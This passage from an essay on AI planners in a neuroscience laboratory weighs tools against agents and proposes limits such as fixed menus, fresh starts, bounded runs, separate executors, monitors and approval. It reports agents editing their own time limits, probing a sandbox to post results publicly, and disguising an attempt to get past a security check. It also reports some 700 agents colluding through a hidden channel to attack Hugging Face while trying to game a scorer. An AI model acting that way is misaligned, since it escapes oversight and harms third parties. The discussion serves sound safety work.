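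Another objection is that no system can work out causes from observations unless it also acts or makes assumptions about causes. Defenders reply that some useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before their effects. The objection is also much weaker when the AI is part of a laboratory, because silencing a cell type with light gives the same information about causes whether a person or the AI does it.

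Critics also worry that a truthful answer could include building an agent. If asked how to cure cancer, for example, the system might list building an AI to do it as one of the steps. Its designers would rely on the guardrail and the people reading the answer to stop this.

LawZero's more recent plans give the system a larger role in checking other AIs. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. This could suit a laboratory, with the generator writing inventive plans and the estimator judging whether they would work. But Bengio's 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, gives the example of using such systems to block dangerous actions by untrusted agents. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, from September 2026, likewise presents the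 system mainly as a monitor for agents. The C$300 million in backing suggests that two governments take the approach seriously, but it is not evidence that the approach works.

### A two-year plan without a memory

The best reason to think that long research programmes need an AI with goals is that such programmes run into surprises. Suppose that five months in, most of the hearing laboratory's new mice turn out not to carry the light-sensitive protein. The old plan is useless, and somebody has to remember its purpose, find another way to achieve it and keep going after the next setback. A system that did this reliably would seem to need a lasting aim, which could lead to instrumental goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that developers cannot simply choose to avoid this, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

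The following arrangement tests this argument. Every month, a person gives a planner the laboratory's question, budget and written record. The planner writes a plan for whatever remains of the two years and stops. The laboratory carries out only the first month of the plan and adds the results to the record before requesting a new plan. The planner keeps no memory between months, so its only information about earlier work comes from the record.

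Let $R_t$ be the record at the start of month $t$, $a$ a possible month of work and $g$ the value of what the laboratory achieves in that month. The best plan satisfies:

$$V_t(R_t)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(a,R_{t+1})+V_{t+1}(R_{t+1})\mid R_t,a\,\big]$$

In the basic equation of dynamic programming, $V_t$ is the most that the laboratory can expect to achieve from month $t$ to the end. The equation does not include the planner's own past. If the record contains everything relevant to the future, and the laboratory keeps valuing results in the same way, a planner that starts afresh each month can do as well as an equally capable one that remembers everything. In principle, then, the AI does not need a lasting aim of its own.

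Suppose the mouse line takes nine months to breed, and the later test justifies nine months of expense. After six months, the test is worth as much as before, but the laboratory has only three more months to pay for. A planner reading the record for the first time therefore has a stronger reason to continue than the original planner had to begin. If the breeding has gone badly, this planner can weigh the extra months against the alternatives without attachment to the old plan.

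No real laboratory writes down everything, and its records are more likely to include what people did than why they did it. If the records say that the laboratory is breeding a line of mice but not which test the mice are for, the next plan may cancel the breeding. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If each monthly plan had a 5% chance of dropping the line for no good reason, the line would survive eight reviews 66% of the time. At 1%, it would survive 92% of the time.

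The laboratory could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each long project and requiring the planner to name the new result that justifies abandoning one. Hunches, such as a technician's vague impression that one mouse has poor hearing, are harder to preserve. The planner could also take almost a month to respond to a surprise unless somebody noticed it and asked for a new plan early. An agent that worked continuously might avoid both problems, but it would not necessarily be more persistent, since the agents in the six-day machine-learning test gave up on ideas too early.

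An AI planner may run for only an hour at a time, even when it produces a two-year research plan. Over those two years, the institution keeps the research question, funding and records, and decides whether to run the planner again. If everyone left the laboratory, the planner would do nothing more, whereas an agent with the same plan and enough access could continue the research.

The laboratory would have the kind of loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about if it made two small changes to the procedure, using a timer to send the record to the planner each month and another program to order whatever the plan listed. Even without these changes, the monthly procedure is partway to such a loop by their standard, because each request would contain new observations and probably the planner's earlier plans.

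People could limit this by writing the record themselves and leaving out the planner's earlier text. The record would still give the planner the results and the laboratory's decisions, but the planner could not use it to pass messages to its later runs in its own words. But people would then have to understand the reason for the mouse line well enough to explain it.

### Could recommendations steer the laboratory?

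People in this arrangement approve each month's work, but approval may not give them much control. Gwern warns that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI's influence through its users would be worrying if the AI had goals of its own.

A planner could change the direction of a research programme without having that as a goal. Suppose that every month it chooses between two equally good experiments, one on the cortex and one on the thalamus, and its training makes it pick the cortex 60% of the time. Over 24 months, it would recommend about 14 cortex experiments instead of 12. An unbiased planner would recommend at least 14 in 27% of such programmes, so the laboratory could not detect the bias from its own history. The effect might also grow, since each cortex experiment would give the laboratory more data and skill in that area.

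An agent determined to study the cortex could do much more. It could save its best arguments for the most important decisions and learn what persuaded each member of the laboratory. The monthly planner cannot remember its past arguments or whom they persuaded, although it might find some of this in the record. If the record shows that people twice rejected cortex experiments because of the cost, the next plan may start with a cheaper version. This would be helpful from an honest planner, but closer to manipulation if the developers had trained the planner on whether scientists accepted its plans.

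The planner's lack of memory also makes it easier to test. The laboratory could make up cases in which the two regions are equally promising and give them to the planner 1,000 times, swapping the regions' names half the time. An unbiased planner would almost never choose the cortex more than 550 times, so 600 would clearly reveal the bias. A year of an agent's work would be much harder to repeat, because its earlier actions would have changed the data, the equipment and the people. But the test would miss a bias that appears only in real decisions, and people have to suspect a bias before they can design a test for it.

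### What would an agent gain?

An agent could be useful even if a tool can write the plan. It could respond to a failed recording at three in the morning, notice details that nobody records and save people the monthly chore of updating the planner. How far this would make a laboratory more competitive depends on how much time people's decisions take. Gwern bases his economic argument on Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share $h$ of each cycle, removing them can make the cycle faster by a factor of at most:

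$$\frac{1}{1-h}$$

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a person caused half the delay, a program could run at most twice as fast. The other rows of the table apply the formula to a laboratory, using invented numbers.

| Process | Share of time spent on or waiting for people | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 50% | 2 times |
| A microscope that waits for people 16 hours a day | 67% | 3 times |
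| A programme in which people deliberate for three months a year | 25% | 1.33 times |
| A monthly plan that people take a day to review | 3% | 1.03 times |

Researchers are therefore under the most pressure to let software make narrow decisions on its own, such as what to record next during the night. These decisions need little planning and seldom depend on a goal that lasts beyond the session. Researchers are under the least pressure to let software plan a whole programme, where a lasting goal would be most worrying.

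Competition depends on good decisions as well as speed, and at the moment, removing people from the choice of programme would probably make the decisions worse. Kosmos's interpretations of its results were often wrong, and reviewers firmly rejected both papers from the six-day test. People who review research plans might one day do more harm than good, as happened in chess. Gwern reports that people at first improved the play of the programs they worked with, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes. But chess programs had a record of many games with clear results, and research planners have no comparable record.

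If planners improve enough to change this, some laboratories will want to let them act. Critics of Scientist AI expect teams whose AI can explore freely to stay ahead of those that restrict it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there". A laboratory that pauses for a day each month to review a tool's plan loses about 3% of its speed. A rival with an agent would have to choose clearly better experiments to get far ahead of it.

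## What goes wrong with long-running agents, and which limits would help in a laboratory?

Some laboratories will run agents for days or weeks, whether or not their research requires it. The best-documented failures of such agents come from computing rather than neuroscience, but three of them show which limits a laboratory would need.

### Three failures in software

The earliest and mildest case involved the AI Scientist, which writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that when some of these experiments hit a time limit, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it wrote a program that kept restarting itself. Sakana's remedy was a sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts what a program can reach.

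The system may not have recognized the time limit as a rule. Its job was to edit code, and it is unclear whether anyone had told it not to change the limit. The case shows that an agent can try to remove a limit because it interferes with the agent's task, without any larger plan. It is now mostly of historical interest, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more capable system, a model trained to work on hard problems for very long periods, which a limited number of the company's staff were using. In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But entrants to the public benchmark it was working on are asked to post their results on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

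The model followed the benchmark's instructions. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had stopped when it did. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

In another task, the model tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt to get past the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI paused access after incidents like these and concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which may explain some of the failures.

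The most serious case also dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that asks them to exploit software flaws. Two researchers from METR, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

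Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks soon found ways to produce the codes without exploiting the flaw, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their logs and disqualify them. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, hoping that private data at Hugging Face would help.

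Wijk and colleagues judged that this wish to understand the scorer, rather than a search for the answers, was the main motive for the attack. They also had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, including about 60 for whom this was the main motive. It labelled about 30 as mainly searching for solutions or records of other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

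As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read the logs. The agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had worked out about two days before the attack. Instead, they broke into another company's systems to learn about a check that did not exist. Their wrong model of the scorer had made useless information look valuable, as in the brainstem example.

The search for information led the agents to exceed their permissions. They wanted the information to get a good score, so the attack does not prove that a system whose only goal was to reduce uncertainty would do the same. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a person.

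### What a laboratory can learn from them

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This number is worrying, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs that went normally.

The July attack also happened under unusual conditions. The agents had been assigned to break into software, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that restrict such work for one of the two models involved. Thousands of agents were running at once. A laboratory that uses one agent to plan recordings would have little reason to recreate any of these conditions.

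But impossible tasks are common in science. Kosmos, for example, drew a conclusion about the cold mouse brains although it lacked the data to settle the question. A more persistent agent connected to a laboratory's network might have searched for the missing data in places it had no permission to access.

Suppose the hearing laboratory's agent cannot tell whether the response fades in the thalamus or the cortex, and a rival laboratory's server holds unpublished recordings that would settle the question. Reading them would have an expected information gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.53 bits for the hearing laboratory's own recording from the thalamus. A list of options written by people would not include the rival's server, but an agent that searched for its own options could find it and rank it first, because the formula does not account for permission.

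A planner that only prints its choice could suggest reading the rival's data, but someone would have to act on it. The software cases are therefore much stronger evidence about agents with network access than about planners in general. They are also better evidence about persistent models than about language models that answer one request and stop.

### Limits for each part of agency

A laboratory can restrict each part of agency separately. The table matches four limits to the properties that they restrict.

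| Property | Limit | In the hearing laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | A fixed menu | The planner can choose only from approved experiments and settings |
| Persistence | Fresh starts | Each run begins with no memory except the record that people keep |
| Horizon | Bounded runs | Each run ends after a set time or number of steps |
| Acting on a choice | A separate executor with approval points | The planner writes an order, and a person or another program checks it and carries it out |

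A fixed menu is the most dependable of the four limits because it works whatever the planner tries to do. If the laser's controller rejects any brightness above a set level, the planner cannot exceed that level, even when a brighter setting would be justified. However, the planner also cannot choose a useful experiment that nobody listed. The laboratory can recover much of that lost benefit by letting the planner propose additions in writing for people to accept or reject.

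A menu of permitted actions can also allow more than its designers realise. The agents in the July attack exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages that OpenAI had provided for installing programs. Agents in a laboratory could exchange messages through a comment box in the ordering system. A menu also doesn't protect against biased advice, because a planner that favours the cortex can do so while proposing only permitted experiments.

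Fresh starts work the same way as in the monthly planning arrangement and carry the same risk of losing anything that people forgot to record. They fail if one run can leave messages for the next. In the July incident, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, so it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more time. The newer agent used the notes to organise the work of hundreds of other agents.

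Clearing the record also does not change the model's tendencies. Agents at OpenAI were using an unauthorised message board in June. The company says it erased the messages on 6 July, when it moved to a new copy of the software store. By 8 July, agents in new runs had begun exchanging messages again. A planner that starts afresh every month can likewise arrive at the same bad idea each time.

Bounded runs limit how long an agent can spend getting round an obstacle. OpenAI's model needed an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox, so a half-hour limit would have ended that attempt. The July attack also provides some evidence that ending runs helps. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside them shut them down, and activity had fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

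If runs are bounded, a long analysis may need several of them, with a person restarting the agent each time. The limit also has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit, as the AI Scientist showed. An agent near the end of its run may also take more risks. During the July incident, coordinating agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to risk their own tasks on experiments whose results would help the rest of the group.

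With a separate executor, the planner has no passwords and cannot move equipment. For routine orders, the executor should be a simple program that compares each order with the approved list, not a second language model, which might treat the planner's arguments as instructions. In the July incident, agents readily took assignments from one another, and over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in.

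An executor should also keep running totals. An order for ten mice may look reasonable for a pilot study, but one order each month adds up to 120 mice in a year. Running totals are a simple way to catch some of the problems that OpenAI found with checking one action at a time. They would not catch a series of permitted experiments that slowly leads the laboratory towards the wrong question.

The main drawback of a separate executor is delay, especially when someone has to change the rules to allow a good but unusual order. The executor should require approval just before dangerous or irreversible steps, as in Exin's mouse operation. King recommends several layers of protection, including restrictions on automatic purchasing, screening by suppliers, physical safety cut-offs and human authorisation for high-risk experiments. Any one layer can fail, but an agent would have to get past all of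 them to do serious harm.

The laboratory also needs to test the whole system, with the model connected to its tools. Ding and colleagues point out that safety results for a model in conversation are not valid evidence about the same model once it can browse the web, run code and use other tools. A planner that behaves well when it can only print text could therefore behave differently once it is connected to a microscope.

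### What approval costs

Approval takes little time when experiments are slow. If an experiment takes 14 days and a person needs one more day to review the next choice, the cycle becomes longer by a factor of:

$$\frac{14+1}{14} \approx 1.07$$

If review added a day to each experiment, the hearing laboratory would complete about 24 experiments a year instead of 26. Most of that day would probably be spent waiting, because reading a plan for one experiment takes an hour or two. If the only qualified reviewer were away for a week, the wait would make the cycle 50% longer, so a second reviewer would help.

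The calculation changes when choices are very frequent or when many experiments run at once.

| Choice | Cost of approving each one | A cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment every 14 days | One day, or about 7% of the cycle | None needed |
| A new tone every second | An hour of tones would take 11 hours if each review lasted 10 seconds | Approve the range of tones and the greatest loudness beforehand |
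| 500 experiments in parallel | 500 person-hours per cycle, at an hour each | Approve groups of experiments that share a design |

The tones come from a small set, so a person can judge them all before the session begins. The program can then choose freely among them while the controller enforces the limits and someone watches the animal.

The 500 parallel experiments are the hardest case. Reviewing them all within a two-week cycle would take more than six people working full time. Reviewing a random sample would take less time but could easily miss a rare mistake. If five of the 500 experiments were dangerous, a sample of 50 would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. If each of the 500 experiments used one of 20 designs, people could review the designs in 20 hours and have software check that each experiment matched its design.

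Reading the logs afterwards is an expensive substitute. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model over six days to investigate roughly 1,300 runs and the messages between them. The logs were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. A laboratory's logs would be much shorter, but people would still learn about an irreversible step only after it had happened.

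Software can also monitor a run and interrupt it. OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole series of actions, and can pause the session and prompt the user to look more closely. OpenAI tested it by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and based it on failures it already knew about.

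Such a monitor can easily interrupt too often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and that the monitor catches 90% of these but also stops 5% of normal runs. People would see about 55 false alarms for every correct one. If it stopped only 0.5% of normal runs, they would see five or six. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious, and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

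King warns that human review may become perfunctory. If one plan in 100 were seriously flawed, a person who reviewed one plan every two weeks would see a flawed one about once every four years, and by then they might have stopped looking for problems. A laboratory could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a plan with a known flaw, as long as the executor had instructions never to run it.

It would also help to require reviewers to write down what result would make the experiment worthwhile, instead of just clicking a button. This takes longer, but a day is enough when the experiment lasts two weeks.

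### Do existing committees already cover this?

Neuroscience already has a form of advance approval. In the United States, a laboratory with federal health funding needs permission from an animal care and use committee before it works with live vertebrates. The laboratory submits a protocol that describes the species, the number of animals, the procedures and how it will limit pain. It must return to the committee before making a significant change. Institutional review boards review research on people in a similar way, and also check that participants will understand what they are agreeing to.

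An AI's choices can fit within this system if the protocol describes every option the AI may choose. The hearing laboratory could ask for permission to use up to 60 mice, play tones within a certain range of pitch and loudness, and silence any of four types of cell. The planner could then choose the next tone or cell type without another review. People would have to submit an amendment before it could use more mice, a different surgery or a new species. The protocol would then also serve as the fixed menu, if the executor enforced it.

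Broad protocols are harder to judge, however. A committee can weigh the likely harm of injecting one therapy into one part of the brain much more easily than the harm of letting an agent inject any of 19 therapies wherever it chooses. The laboratory could instead submit the agent's choice of therapy and target for approval before any injection. This would be slower, but the committee would know which procedure it was approving.

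The sequence of experiments can matter as well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of an AI that skips necessary safety tests on cells and goes straight to animals because this is more efficient. To prevent this, a protocol would have to state that a treatment must pass the cell test first, rather than just list both kinds of test as permitted. The executor would also need to check the result before releasing any order that involved an animal.

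Studies of people are straightforward if the program selects from material that a review board has already seen. A board could approve 500 questions and let software decide which to ask next. A language model that writes new questions during the session is harder to approve, because nobody can read them beforehand. Participants also cannot give informed consent to a topic that nobody expected. Having the model write the questions a week earlier would solve most of these problems, but would make the session somewhat less flexible.

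*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that these committees may face many more proposals once AI can write them. If the number of proposals doubled and the committees did not grow, their members would have half as much time for each one and would be more likely to approve it out of habit. Laboratories could help by having people screen out weak proposals before submission.

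A committee's main job is to protect animals or participants, so even a careful one has no particular reason to examine whether the planner has access to another laboratory's server or keeps favouring the cortex. The laboratory needs its own checks for these problems.

### Refusing dangerous goals

The limits described so far mostly protect a laboratory from its planner, but a person might also use a planner to do harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that one of the main barriers to misusing biology has been practical skill, which people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. A system that both plans and runs experiments could weaken this barrier, which is another reason to keep the executor separate and check who is using it.

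Gottweis and colleagues tested whether Co-Scientist would reject dangerous research goals. They compiled 1,200 harmful goals covering 40 scientific and biomedical topics, and slightly more than 2,000 safe ones, which would show whether the system was simply refusing everything. They report that Co-Scientist passed all the checks, but describe the analysis as preliminary. They have not published the goals, which are sensitive, though other researchers can request them.

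This is a good result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 400, even if Co-Scientist rejected all 1,200 harmful goals and those goals were a random sample of what malicious users would ask. Users could also reword a rejected request or divide it into several harmless-looking questions, and the published account does not report a test of this.

The test also covered only the goals that people typed in. Gottweis and colleagues recognise that a safe goal can lead to an unsafe hypothesis, and Co-Scientist's default criteria include safety partly for this reason. But a filter at the start cannot catch a danger that appears later in the run, so the laboratory would also have to check the hypotheses and proposed experiments before anyone ordered the materials.
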